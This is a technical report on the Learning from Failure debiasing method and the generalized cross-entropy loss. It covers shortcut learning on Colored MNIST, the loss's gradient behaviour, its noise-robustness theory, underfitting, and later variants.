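# Generalized cross-entropy in Learning from Failure: how training shifts toward bias-conflicting examples

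## Shortcuts, and why networks learn the easy ones first

Learning from Failure (LfF) is a method for training image classifiers on data in which an irrelevant feature, such as colour or background, predicts the label almost perfectly. Nam, Cha and colleagues introduced it in *Learning from Failure* (2020). The method trains two neural networks together. The first comes to rely on the irrelevant feature, and its errors determine which examples count most in training the second.

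The design depends on the claim that networks learn an irrelevant feature before the relevant one when the irrelevant feature is easier to learn. This claim fits the datasets in the original paper well. Later work has explained much of the mechanism and has also found cases where networks don't learn the easier feature first.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as a digit from 0 to 9 for a picture of a handwritten digit. A neural network does this by using many adjustable weights to compute a score for each label from the pixels. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials.

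Training also needs a measure of error, and the standard one is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the labelled class. An untrained network with ten classes gives each a probability of roughly 0.1, so its loss starts near 2.3 (using natural logarithms). When p reaches 0.99, the loss is only 0.01.

Gradient descent then changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. In practice, the computer estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples at each step, so the method is usually called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Below, "ordinary training" means training a single network with SGD, with every example counting equally.

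An important property of cross-entropy for LfF is that its gradient with respect to the score of the labelled class has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. This gradient drives the weight update, and its size is close to 1 for an example the network gets badly wrong but only 0.01 for one it already fits with probability 0.99.

### Shortcuts and the Colored MNIST dataset

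This procedure does not specify which feature of the image the network should use, so the network can use any feature that lowers the loss. The *target attribute* is the feature that the classifier is meant to use, and a *shortcut* (or bias attribute) is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. People have to make this distinction because, as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues point out in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a dataset does not specify its own task. They give the example of a car classifier that could use either the body of the car or the highway behind it. Both features lower the training loss, but only the car body still works when the car is parked in a field.

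Colored MNIST is the standard small-scale test case. MNIST consists of grey-scale images of handwritten digits, and Nam and colleagues added colour to them. They drew ten colours at random, paired each digit with one, and gave most images of a digit a slightly perturbed version of its paired colour. The remaining images got one of the other nine colours. In this report's running example, 99% of the images of each digit have its paired colour. The target attribute is the shape of the digit, and colour is the shortcut.

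Suppose most 3s are green and most 7s are red. A green 3 is a *bias-aligned* example, because colour alone would classify it correctly. A red 3 is correctly labelled but *bias-conflicting*, because colour alone would classify it as a 7. Of the 60,000 training images in the 99% version, 59,400 are bias-aligned and only 600 are bias-conflicting, or about 60 per digit.

A network that used only colour would be right on 99% of the training images. To detect such a network, Nam and colleagues measured accuracy on an unbiased test set, which has equal numbers of every combination of digit and colour. Only one in ten of these test images is bias-aligned, so the network would score 10% on the full set and zero on the bias-conflicting images.

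In Learning from Failure's second dataset, Corrupted CIFAR-10, the target attribute is one of ten kinds of photographed object instead of a digit, and the shortcut is one of ten types of image corruption instead of a colour. One version uses corruptions such as snow, fog and JPEG compression, and the other uses mainly noise and blur.

### The swap experiment

We can't predict from a strong correlation between colour and digit alone which of the two a network will use. To find out, Nam and colleagues trained one network to name the digit, with colour as the shortcut, and another to name the colour, with the digit as the shortcut. The correlation was equally strong in both cases. For comparison, they also trained on data without the correlation.

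| Dataset | Target attribute | Shortcut | Unbiased test accuracy, biased training data | Unbiased test accuracy, unbiased training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Colored MNIST | Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | Object | Corruption | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | Corruption | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |

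Accuracy on digits falls by almost half when the network can rely on colour instead, but accuracy on colour barely changes when it can rely on the digits. The fall is even steeper on Corrupted CIFAR-10, whose two versions give almost identical results.

*Learning from Failure* calls a bias *malignant* if training on the biased data lowers accuracy on an unbiased test set compared with training on unbiased data, and *benign* if it does not. The paper's explanation is that a bias is malignant when the shortcut is easier to learn than the target attribute. Color is easier to learn than digit shape, so training on data where the two are correlated harms a digit classifier but not a color classifier.

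This is partly circular, because the main evidence that colour is "easier" is that the network ends up using it. Another experiment provides a little more evidence. When Nam and colleagues made the corruptions in CIFAR-10 more severe, and so easier to recognise, the unbiased test accuracy of ordinary training fell from 35.37% at the mildest level to 22.72% at the harshest. However, severe corruption also hides the object, so this comparison changes the difficulty of both features at once. A cleaner test needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on which feature the network learns, and later theoretical work supplied one.

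The ordinary network on Colored MNIST also learned a fair amount about shape. It classified 44.83% of the bias-conflicting test images correctly, while a rule based only on colour would have got none right. It learned more about shape when the training set contained more bias-conflicting examples. Unbiased test accuracy rose from 35.34% when they made up 0.5% of the training set to 77.63% when they made up 5%.

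### What the loss curves look like

The final accuracies do not show when each feature was learned, so Nam and colleagues plotted the training loss separately for bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples. Under a malignant bias, the bias-aligned loss drops quickly to nearly zero. The bias-conflicting loss rises at first and starts to fall only once the bias-aligned loss is close to zero. Under a benign bias, the two curves are almost indistinguishable.

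The loss on bias-conflicting examples rises at first because the network learns to predict the digit from its colour. In the 99% version, a network that uses only colour minimizes its average loss by giving probability 0.99 to the digit paired with that colour and dividing the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other nine. A green 3 then has a loss of 0.01. A red 3 gets a probability of about 0.001 for its true label, so its loss is about 6.8, up from 2.3 at the start of training. The average loss still falls by roughly 97%, to about 0.08, because there are 99 bias-aligned examples for every bias-conflicting one.

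The later decline occurs because the bias-aligned examples produce smaller gradients as their loss approaches zero, so a growing share of the total gradient comes from the bias-conflicting examples.

### Why the shortcut slows down everything else

Although the exceptions eventually dominate the gradient, the total gradient is by then small. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, worked out how small for a problem with two classes. Let λ be the share of training examples on which the shortcut gives the right label. Once the network has made the best use of the shortcut, it gives probability λ to the class that the shortcut indicates. The calculation then goes as follows:

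- The bias-aligned examples are a share λ of the data, and each pushes toward the target attribute with strength 1 − λ.
- The bias-conflicting examples are a share 1 − λ of the data, and each pushes with strength λ.
- Together they push with strength 2λ(1 − λ). Without a shortcut, an untrained network would give every example a probability of 1/2, for a total push of 1/2.

The ratio is 4λ(1 − λ), which is 0.36 at λ = 0.9. At λ = 0.99 it is about 0.04, so the network starts learning the target attribute at about 1/25 of the normal speed. Half of the remaining gradient then comes from the 1% of examples that conflict with the shortcut, which is a good reason to give those examples more weight. This result assumes an idealised network in which one part has fully learned the shortcut while the rest still outputs roughly zero.

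Researchers call the general phenomenon gradient starvation, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) took the term from earlier work and defined it formally. A feature learned quickly takes away the gradient from which the network could have learned other features. The paper illustrates this with two classes of points on a plane. Moving the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, made a network with 500 hidden units ignore the vertical coordinate altogether. Neither longer training nor several common forms of regularisation made the network use it again. The paper also proves, for a simplified linear model of a wide network with two coupled features, that strengthening the dominant feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one.

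A network can also eliminate its remaining loss without learning the target attribute. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, simulated a problem in which the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time and was easier to learn than the target attribute. When the inputs contained only these two attributes, the network learned the shortcut first, then switched to the target attribute after the shortcut failed on the exceptions. When each input also carried its own random noise, the network used the noise to recognise each exception. Training loss went to zero, which left the network no reason to learn the target attribute, so it failed on new bias-conflicting examples.

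A falling loss on bias-conflicting training images can mean that the network is learning shapes or that it is memorising 600 pictures. Test accuracy helps to distinguish the two. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, a network trained in the ordinary way on the 99% version classified only 14.24% of bias-conflicting test images correctly.

### How general is the learning order?

The idea that networks learn in a typical order is older than LfF. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones. Accuracy on clean validation data peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then declined as they fitted the random labels. The networks learned common patterns before they memorised noise. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) still takes this finding as background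 for its experiments.

Nam and colleagues explicitly compare their loss curves to this result, with the shortcut in place of the common pattern. The comparison is reasonable but imperfect, because networks in the 2017 experiments fitted mislabelled examples last, whereas LfF needs the examples learned last to be correct and informative.

Two papers from 2026 give evidence that networks learn shortcuts first. In one, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) trained a standard image network on Waterbirds, a dataset in which land birds mostly appear against land and water birds against water. During training, they showed the network birds and backgrounds separately. For land birds on land, the largest group, the network's scores settled much faster for the background alone than for the bird alone.

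They also prove a result, for a simplified model of wide networks, that closely matches the early part of the loss curves. With two classes, guessing gives a loss of log 2. For some initial period, the expected loss is below log 2 for every bias-aligned example and above it for every bias-conflicting one. This happens when the strength of the shortcut, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds the strength of the target attribute, where α is the share of bias-aligned examples. At α = 0.99 the multiplier is 0.98, so the shortcut needs to be only slightly stronger than the target attribute. At α = 0.6 the multiplier is 0.2, so the shortcut would have to be more than five times as strong.

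*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) avoids the linear simplification and follows a small nonlinear network through its whole training. The inputs are long lists of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ (the target feature), so neither entry is useful alone. The third entry (the shortcut) matches the label most of the time. Early in training both features grow at a similar rate, but the shortcut gets a much larger initial push. Once the shortcut dominates, it suppresses the growth of the target feature. As the inputs get longer, accuracy tends to 100% on bias-aligned examples and to zero on bias-conflicting ones, even with roughly as much data as would be enough to learn the target feature if there were no shortcut.

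That proof covers only an extreme case, in which the share of bias-conflicting examples shrinks toward zero as the inputs grow. In simulations with a larger, fixed share, some neurons learned the target feature later in training while others kept the shortcut. This agrees with the Colored MNIST results, where more bias-conflicting examples in training led to better use of digit shape.

Qiu and colleagues pose the most serious challenge to the assumption that networks learn shortcuts first. They built artificial datasets in which they could set the complexity of each feature. When the shortcut was far simpler than the target attribute, the network learned them in two phases, as LfF assumes. When both features had a layered structure, with simple parts that help in learning the harder parts, the network learned the two at the same time. They then tried two methods related to LfF, Just Train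 Twice and SPARE, which use a network from early in training to find the bias-conflicting examples. On the layered data, and on a harder image dataset, the examples these methods selected overlapped poorly with the true bias-conflicting ones, and accuracy on the minority did not improve. Qiu and colleagues did not test LfF in that comparison, but they list it among the methods that share the assumption. They also argue that such methods look more dependable than they are because the popular benchmarks mostly have very easy shortcuts.

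Training settings also affect how much networks rely on shortcuts. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that larger steps in gradient descent reduced this reliance in tests that included Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. They attribute the effect partly to bias-conflicting examples that the network gets confidently wrong, because these push hardest on the weights. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared SGD with Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately. Networks trained with Adam learned a wider range of features and did better on six benchmarks with shortcuts. Adam is unlikely to solve the problem, though, because Nam and colleagues used it in all their experiments, including those behind the fall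 from 96.41% to 50.34%.

The evidence supports the claim that networks tend to learn a shortcut first when it is clearly simpler than the target attribute and exceptions to it are rare. Colored MNIST easily meets both conditions, but a real dataset may not, and this can be hard to check without labels for the shortcut.

### Learning from Failure in outline

LfF uses this learning order to find bias-conflicting examples without labels for the shortcut. It trains two networks at the same time on the same batches.

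The *biased network*, f_B, is meant to learn the shortcut. It is trained with generalized cross-entropy (GCE), which shifts weight toward examples the network already fits, compared with ordinary cross-entropy. Early in training these examples are mostly bias-aligned, so GCE strengthens the network's reliance on colour.

The *debiased network*, f_D, is the one the user keeps. It trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but each example has a weight that is high when the biased network's loss on it is large compared with the debiased network's own. A red 3 that the biased network misclassifies as a 7 gets a weight close to 1, and a green 3 gets a small one. The emphasis on hard examples comes entirely from this weight, since GCE emphasizes easy examples and applies only to the biased network.

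The user still has to judge that the shortcut is easier to learn than the target attribute, and the training set has to contain some bias-conflicting examples. If every 3 were green, the biased network would produce no failures to learn from.

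## The generalized cross-entropy loss and its gradient

*Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) introduced the loss that trains the biased network. Its purpose was to help classifiers learn well when some training labels are wrong. The loss gives little influence to an example if the network currently assigns its label a low probability, since that label may be wrong. LfF later used this property to make a network rely on a shortcut.

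For a single example, the loss is

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability the network gives to the labelled class and q is a constant between 0 and 1 that the user sets before training. Zhang and Sabuncu settled on q = 0.7 for their main experiments, and the worked examples below use the same value.

### From cross-entropy to mean absolute error

The constant q moves the loss between two older losses. As q approaches 0, the fraction's numerator and denominator both approach 0, so we can find the limit with L'Hôpital's rule by differentiating each with respect to q. The numerator becomes −p^q log p and the denominator becomes 1. Since p^q tends to 1, the limit is −log p, which is cross-entropy (CE).

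At q = 1 the loss is 1 − p. This is half the mean absolute error (MAE), which sums the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and their targets (1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others). The labelled class contributes 1 − p to that sum, and the other classes together contribute another 1 − p. The factor of two doesn't change which network has the lowest loss.

The losses differ most on examples the network gets badly wrong. CE has no upper limit and reaches 4.6 at p = 0.01 and 6.9 at p = 0.001. GCE can't exceed 1/q, which is about 1.43 at q = 0.7, and it is already 1.37 at p = 0.01. The two losses are almost equal on a well-fitted example. At p = 0.9, CE is 0.105 and GCE is 0.102.

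### How hard each example pulls

Training responds to the slope of the loss and not to its height. The derivative of GCE with respect to p is −p^(q−1), and that of CE is −1/p. The first is p^q times the second. A change in any of the network's weights affects the loss only through p, so the same factor applies to the whole gradient:

gradient of GCE = p^q × gradient of CE

Training with GCE therefore amounts to training with CE with each example weighted by p^q, which changes with the network's prediction. At q = 0.7, this weight is 0.93 for an example at p = 0.9 and 0.04 for one at p = 0.01.

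The gradient on the labelled class's score (logit) has size 1 − p under CE. GCE multiplies this by p^q, so the size becomes p^q(1 − p). The table compares this "pull" for four losses, including focal loss, which is explained below.

| Probability of labelled class | CE | GCE, q = 0.7 | Half of MAE (q = 1) | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.0099 | 1.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 1.10 |
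| 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.316 | 0.242 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.090 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.000003 |

Under CE, the gradient with respect to the labeled class's logit is 9.9 times as large for an example at p = 0.01 as for one at p = 0.9. Under GCE with q = 0.7, it is only about 0.42 times as large, so the example at p = 0.9 now has the larger gradient.

The GCE pull, p^q(1 − p), is small when p is near 0 or 1. Setting its derivative to zero puts the peak at p = q/(1 + q), which is about 0.41 at q = 0.7, so partly fitted examples pull harder than fully fitted ones. An example at p = 0.99 pulls very little under any of these losses, and even under GCE it pulls only a quarter as hard as an example at p = 0.01.

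GCE does not emphasise hard examples, although Zhang and Sabuncu correctly write that it gives more attention than MAE to examples whose labels disagree with the prediction. In the first row of the table, GCE pulls about four times as hard as half of MAE, but both pull far less than CE does. Zhang and Sabuncu also describe MAE as treating every sample equally. This is true of its slope with respect to p but not of its pull on the score, because changing the score barely moves p when p is close to zero.

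Focal loss, like GCE, resembles CE with an extra factor, but it reduces the influence of easy examples rather than hard ones. Lin and colleagues introduced it for object detection in 2017, and *Active Negative Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses it as a building block for its own losses. Focal loss multiplies CE by (1 − p)^γ, where γ is a positive constant, which shrinks the loss on examples the network already fits confidently. With γ = 2, the gradient with respect to the labeled class's logit is about 370 times as large at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.9.

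### Why the loss tolerates wrong labels

Suppose a picture of a cat is labelled "truck". A network that has learned what cats look like may give "truck" a probability of 0.01. Under CE, the gradient from this example is almost as large as possible, and the network eventually memorises the wrong label. Under GCE, the gradient is 25 times smaller.

There is also a theory behind the loss, which starts from an idealised kind of error called uniform noise. Each label is wrong with probability η, and all the wrong classes are equally likely. With c classes, the expected loss on the noisy labels is then

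noisy loss = (1 − ηc/(c − 1)) × clean loss + η/(c − 1) × (loss summed over all c possible labels)

Researchers call the loss *symmetric* if the final sum is the same for every prediction. The noisy loss is then a rescaled and shifted version of the clean loss, so the same classifier minimises both. Ghosh and colleagues proved this in 2015 and 2017, and *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) gives a short derivation. The result requires a noise rate below (c − 1)/c, or 90% with ten classes, because beyond that point the true label is no longer the most common one.

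Half of MAE, 1 − p, is symmetric because its sum over all c classes is always c − 1. CE is not symmetric, and its sum has no upper limit. GCE is in between, because its sum varies within fixed limits. Zhang and Sabuncu showed that these limits are (c − c^(1−q))/q and (c − 1)/q, which are about 11.4 and 12.9 for ten classes and q = 0.7.

Because the sum can vary only this much, wrong labels can shift the best classifier only so far. Take the classifier with the lowest possible GCE loss on the noisy labels. Its GCE loss on clean labels exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

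η(c^(1−q) − 1) / (q(c − 1 − ηc))

This bound on the excess risk falls to zero at q = 1. With ten classes, q = 0.7 and 40% noise, the bound is 0.11, a tenth of the loss from guessing uniformly (1.14). At 80% noise the bound is about 1.14, so it no longer rules out a classifier as bad as guessing.

The bound assumes that the noise is uniform and that training finds the global minimum. Zhang and Sabuncu prove a weaker result for class-dependent noise, where some classes are more likely to be confused than others. It requires that some classifier has zero loss on clean labels and that the correct label is more likely than any single wrong one. It bounds the difference in loss only on the noisy labels, not on the clean ones.

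A more basic limitation is that the theory concerns expected loss, which in effect assumes unlimited data. On a finite training set, a large enough network can fit every wrong label perfectly, which gives zero loss under CE, GCE and MAE. In practice, GCE therefore helps mainly by slowing the memorisation of wrong labels.

Users also care more about the error rate than about GCE loss. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) bounds the error rate in terms of the loss, for a family of losses that includes CE, GCE and MAE. If a classifier's GCE loss is within ε of the best possible, its error rate is within √(2c^q ε) of the best possible. For CE, the bound is √(2ε). These bounds apply when the set of available classifiers contains the best possible one, and otherwise they have extra terms.

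Minimising GCE loss therefore also minimises the error rate, but the guarantee weakens as the number of classes grows. At q = 0.7, the factor multiplying √ε is 3.2 with ten classes and 15.9 with a thousand, compared with 1.4 for CE. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, extends the analysis to classifiers with bounded scores and shows that the square-root relationship holds generally for smooth losses in this family.

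When we combine the two results for the example with 40% noise, where the excess loss is 0.11, the simplified formula gives a bound above 100%. The full version of the bound by Mao and colleagues is tighter, but still allows an error rate about 72 percentage points above the best possible. The theory explains why a larger q should help against uniform noise, but its bounds are far too loose to predict the accuracies that GCE achieves.

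### Truncated GCE

Zhang and Sabuncu also proposed a stricter version, truncated GCE, which is constant whenever p is at or below a threshold k, so examples in that range have no gradient and don't affect training. Above the threshold it equals ordinary GCE. For thresholds of 0.3 or more, the sum of the loss over all labels varies less than it does for GCE, which implies greater tolerance of noise.

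They used k = 0.5, but with ten classes p starts near 0.1, so the truncated loss would at first discard nearly every example. They therefore trained on all the data first, for 40 epochs (passes through the training set) on CIFAR-10 and 80 on CIFAR-100. Every ten epochs after that, they used the version of the network with the best validation accuracy so far to select the examples with p above k, and continued training on those alone.

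This procedure assumes that the network can already distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones. It also discards correctly labelled examples that are difficult for the network.

### The 2018 experiments

Zhang and Sabuncu tested their losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. They corrupted labels in the training and validation data, kept the test labels clean and ran every experiment five times. The table gives average test accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets, at the epoch with the highest validation accuracy.

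| Dataset | Noise | CE | MAE | GCE | Truncated GCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40% uniform | 81.88% | 67.00% | 87.13% | 87.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% uniform | 53.82% | 38.63% | 64.07% | 67.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% class-dependent | 80.11% | 45.52% | 76.74% | 82.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% uniform | 48.20% | 9.03% | 61.77% | 62.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% class-dependent | 42.74% | 8.20% | 47.22% | 47.66% |

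At 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, generalized cross-entropy (GCE) beat cross-entropy (CE) by more than five percentage points, a strong result for such a small change to the training code. Mean absolute error (MAE) has the best theoretical guarantee, but its accuracy is the lowest in every row because networks struggle to learn with it. On clean CIFAR-100, a network trained with MAE peaked at 38.29% accuracy over 2,000 epochs, while one trained with CE reached 39.92% after seven epochs.

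GCE did worse than CE on CIFAR-10 when 40% of the labels in certain classes were wrong, and slightly worse at 30%. The errors included swapping the labels of cats and dogs and labeling trucks as automobiles. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that the network may have become confident in wrong labels because the classes look alike. GCE protects against a wrong label only while the network gives that label a low probability, and a network can easily give "dog" a high probability for a picture of a cat.

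The training curves show the trade-off in choosing q. On clean data, a larger q slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy. On noisy data, a network trained with CE first improved and then overfitted the wrong labels, as Arpit and colleagues had found. A larger q delayed the overfitting, and with 20% noise, q = 0.8 prevented it for the whole run. Noisier labels required a larger q for the same effect.

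A further experiment shows that GCE often only delays overfitting. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a small network with 40% noise and no data augmentation, and measured accuracy after 100 epochs, long after overfitting had begun. GCE scored 64.79% and CE 62.38%, a much smaller gap than in the main experiments. MAE scored 74.31% and truncated GCE 79.12%.

### Underfitting

Later comparisons confirmed GCE's advantage over CE on noisy labels but found that it did much worse on clean data with many classes. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, GCE scored 82.44% on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, against 58.19% for CE. On clean CIFAR-100, it scored 61.62%, against 71.14% for CE. It also scored slightly lower than CE (59.44% against 61.20%) on a 50-class portion of WebVision, a collection of web images with real label errors. Several newer losses did better than both.

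Lemire Paquin and colleagues used the same code but tuned weight decay, a penalty on large weights, separately for each loss, which made the comparison fairer to CE. GCE then led CE by less than five points on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise (74.28% against 69.69%) and trailed it by about 16 points on clean CIFAR-100 (61.37% against 77.25%).

The number of classes matters because more classes make the initial gradient smaller. A new network gives each of c classes a probability of roughly 1/c, so at q = 0.7 the initial pull on the labelled score is about 0.18 with 10 classes, 0.04 with 100 and 0.008 with 1,000. The pull under CE is at least 0.9 in all three cases. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023), in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, analysed this problem for a range of bounded losses. A new network's scores have roughly the same distribution regardless of the number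 of classes. But the scores at which a bounded loss has a sizeable gradient move upward as the number of classes increases. Eventually the two ranges barely overlap, and examples get the small gradient that the loss would normally give to outliers.

Staats and colleagues add a constant to the labelled class's score during training, which raises p enough for learning to begin. The constant depends only on the number of classes. For MAE, they choose it so that the labelled class starts with an average probability of 0.15. They found that this adjustment allowed GCE to learn the full WebVision dataset, which has 1,000 classes. They also show how to calculate a suitable q from the number of classes without training any networks.

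Choosing q by trial can be unreliable because a value that works for one network may fail for another. Shitara and Ochiai (2026), in *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise*, trained three kinds of network to recognise 2,731 signs from American Sign Language. With 20% of the labels wrong, the ST-GCN network needed q = 0.4. Its accuracy averaged 46.2% over three runs, against 36.2% for CE, but an exploratory run at q = 0.1 reached only 29.41%. A second network, SPOTER, failed to converge at q = 0.4 and did well at q = 0.1. GCE's results also varied far more between runs than CE's.

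Shitara and Ochiai also question how much of the benefit comes from the shape of the loss. In a separate task, recognising continuous signing, they added either CE or GCE as an extra loss term with the same weight. The word error rate was 26.7% with CE and 23.9% with GCE, but the CE term's gradient was about 150 times as large at the start of training. When they reduced its weight to match, the error rate with CE fell to 24.8%, so about two-thirds of the apparent gain came from a weaker gradient. They ran each setting only once, on a task with unusual training labels, and didn't show that the same is true of image classification. Still, comparing CE and GCE at the same learning rate changes both the shape of the loss and the size of its gradient.

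### Symmetrised and minimax versions

Two papers from 2026 propose ways to keep GCE's noise tolerance without the underfitting. Lemire Paquin and colleagues subtract from any loss its average over all possible labels, which always produces a symmetric loss. Applied to CE, this gives the *unhinged* loss, which equals the average score minus the score of the labelled class. Its gradient with respect to the scores has the same size for every example, however well the network fits it.

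MAE limits the damage from wrong labels by nearly ignoring badly fitted examples. The unhinged loss instead keeps learning from well-fitted examples, which can then outweigh the errors. The symmetrised version of GCE combines both strategies, with q setting the balance. On clean CIFAR-100, it scored 74.62%, compared with 77.25% for CE and 61.37% for GCE. With 40% uniform noise, it scored 63.48%, ahead of GCE at 56.42% and CE at 47.75%.

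Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, attribute the underfitting to GCE not being convex in the network's scores. As the score for the labelled class falls, GCE rises and then levels off near 1/q. A convex loss cannot level off like this, because its slope never gets shallower as the loss rises. Gradients are small in the flat region, which is where an untrained network starts when there are many classes.

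Their minimax version minimizes the expected loss under the worst plausible data distribution. A distribution is plausible if its average features are close to those of the training data. The solution replaces softmax with a rule that depends on q. A class with score f has probability (1 + q(f + φ))^(1/q), or zero if 1 + q(f + φ) is negative, where φ is the same for all classes and makes the probabilities add up to one. The loss is −f − φ, where f is the score of the labelled class, and it is convex in the scores. There is no general formula for φ, so the training code finds it by bisection. As q approaches 0, the rule becomes softmax and the loss becomes CE.

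With q fixed at about 0.71, this version learned faster than GCE on clean CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and reached higher accuracy on the 50-class WebVision data. The results are less clear-cut when Bondugula and colleagues choose q for both methods by cross-validation:

| Dataset | Uniform noise | CE | GCE | Minimax GCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 40% | 87.40% | 89.74% | 88.65% |
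| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 77.31% | 83.80% | 83.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 64.66% | 64.82% | 64.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 52.51% | 56.66% | 58.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 42.32% | 51.37% | 52.65% |

Minimax GCE has a small advantage on noisy CIFAR-100 and none in the other rows. Ordinary GCE with a tuned q also matches CE on clean CIFAR-100, which suggests that much of the underfitting in other comparisons comes from a poor choice of q. Minimax GCE has a clearer advantage over GCE in calibration, or how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, its calibration error was 23.54%, compared with 37.16% for GCE, but CE's was much lower at 6.06%.

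Minimax GCE would not suit LfF's biased network, however, because hard examples would still have larger gradients than easy ones. The loss is convex in the scores, so lowering the labelled class's score can never shrink the gradient with respect to that score. With two classes and q = 0.7, the gradient at p = 0.01 is 2.3 times as large as at p = 0.9, compared with 9.9 times under CE. GCE gives the easier example the larger gradient only because it is not convex.

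## Training the first network to rely on the shortcut

An ordinary network trained on Colored MNIST learns colour first and then some digit shape. LfF's biased network must not learn shape, because the method identifies bias-conflicting images, such as a red 3, only by this network's high loss on them. Nam and colleagues use GCE to keep the network relying on colour.

### The amplification loop

On Colored MNIST with 99% bias-aligned images, an untrained network gives every label a probability of about 0.1, so GCE with q = 0.7 multiplies every example's cross-entropy gradient by about 0.2 (0.1^0.7). At this point, GCE weights bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images about equally. Colour has an advantage over digit shape only because it is easy to learn and predicts the correct label for 99% of the images.

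A feedback loop then develops:

1. The bias-aligned images push the network to connect each colour with its digit. The probability of the correct label soon rises for green 3s. It falls for red 3s, because the network now expects a red image to be a 7.
2. The factor p^q moves with these probabilities. When p has reached 0.5 for a green 3 and dropped to 0.056 for a red one, GCE multiplies their gradients by 0.62 and 0.13.
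3. The next updates therefore depend even more on the green 3s. They strengthen the connection between colour and digit, which widens the gap in p again.

The effect is clearest in a network that uses only colour. Suppose it gives some probability to the digit paired with the colour and divides the rest evenly among the other nine digits. The table shows the share of the total gradient with respect to the labelled scores that comes from the 1% of images that are bias-conflicting.

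| Probability given to the paired digit | Share of pull under CE | Share of pull under GCE, q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.50 | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.90 | 9.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 0.9% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 1.7% |

Under CE, the bias-conflicting images supply half the gradient once the network is 99% sure of the digit paired with each colour. Under GCE, their share stays below 2% up to that point. This difference matters because the network can lower its loss on a green 3 by using either colour or shape, so only the bias-conflicting images can teach it to rely on shape when the two disagree.

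Under CE, a colour-only network minimises its average loss by giving the paired digit a probability of 0.99. Under GCE, the best probabilities are proportional to each digit's frequency among images of that colour, raised to the power 1/(1 − q), which is about 3.3 at q = 0.7. The paired digit is 891 times as common as any other digit in the same colour, so the ideal colour-only network under GCE would give it almost seven billion times the probability of any other digit. Training ends long before the network reaches that ratio, because the gradients become tiny. However, the average GCE loss still falls as the paired digit's probability rises above 0.99, so the network's cross-entropy on a red 3 can keep rising past 6.8, its value for the best colour-only network under CE.

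The GCE formula has no term for colour, so the loop strengthens whatever the network fits first. If the task were to name the colour and digit shape were the shortcut, the same loop would strengthen colour, the target attribute.

### Bias-conflicting examples as wrong labels

A NeurIPS reviewer of Nam and colleagues' paper pointed out that Zhang and Sabuncu designed GCE to prevent overfitting, whereas the biased network seems to need to overfit more to the shortcut.

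Whether a label counts as noise depends on which rule the network is supposed to learn. If the task were to name the digit paired with each colour, and red were paired with 7, the correct label for a red 3 would be 7, and its actual label, 3, would be an error. For that task, Colored MNIST has 1% label noise, and GCE limits the effect of the exceptions on learning the colour rule, just as it limits the effect of a cat labelled "truck" on a cat classifier.

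The noise is also nearly uniform, which is the kind the theory handles best. Each bias-conflicting image has one of the nine other colours at random, so the "wrong" labels for any colour are spread almost evenly over the other digits. With 1% uniform noise, ten classes and q = 0.7, Zhang and Sabuncu's bound on the excess loss is about 0.0016, compared with a loss of 1.14 for guessing.

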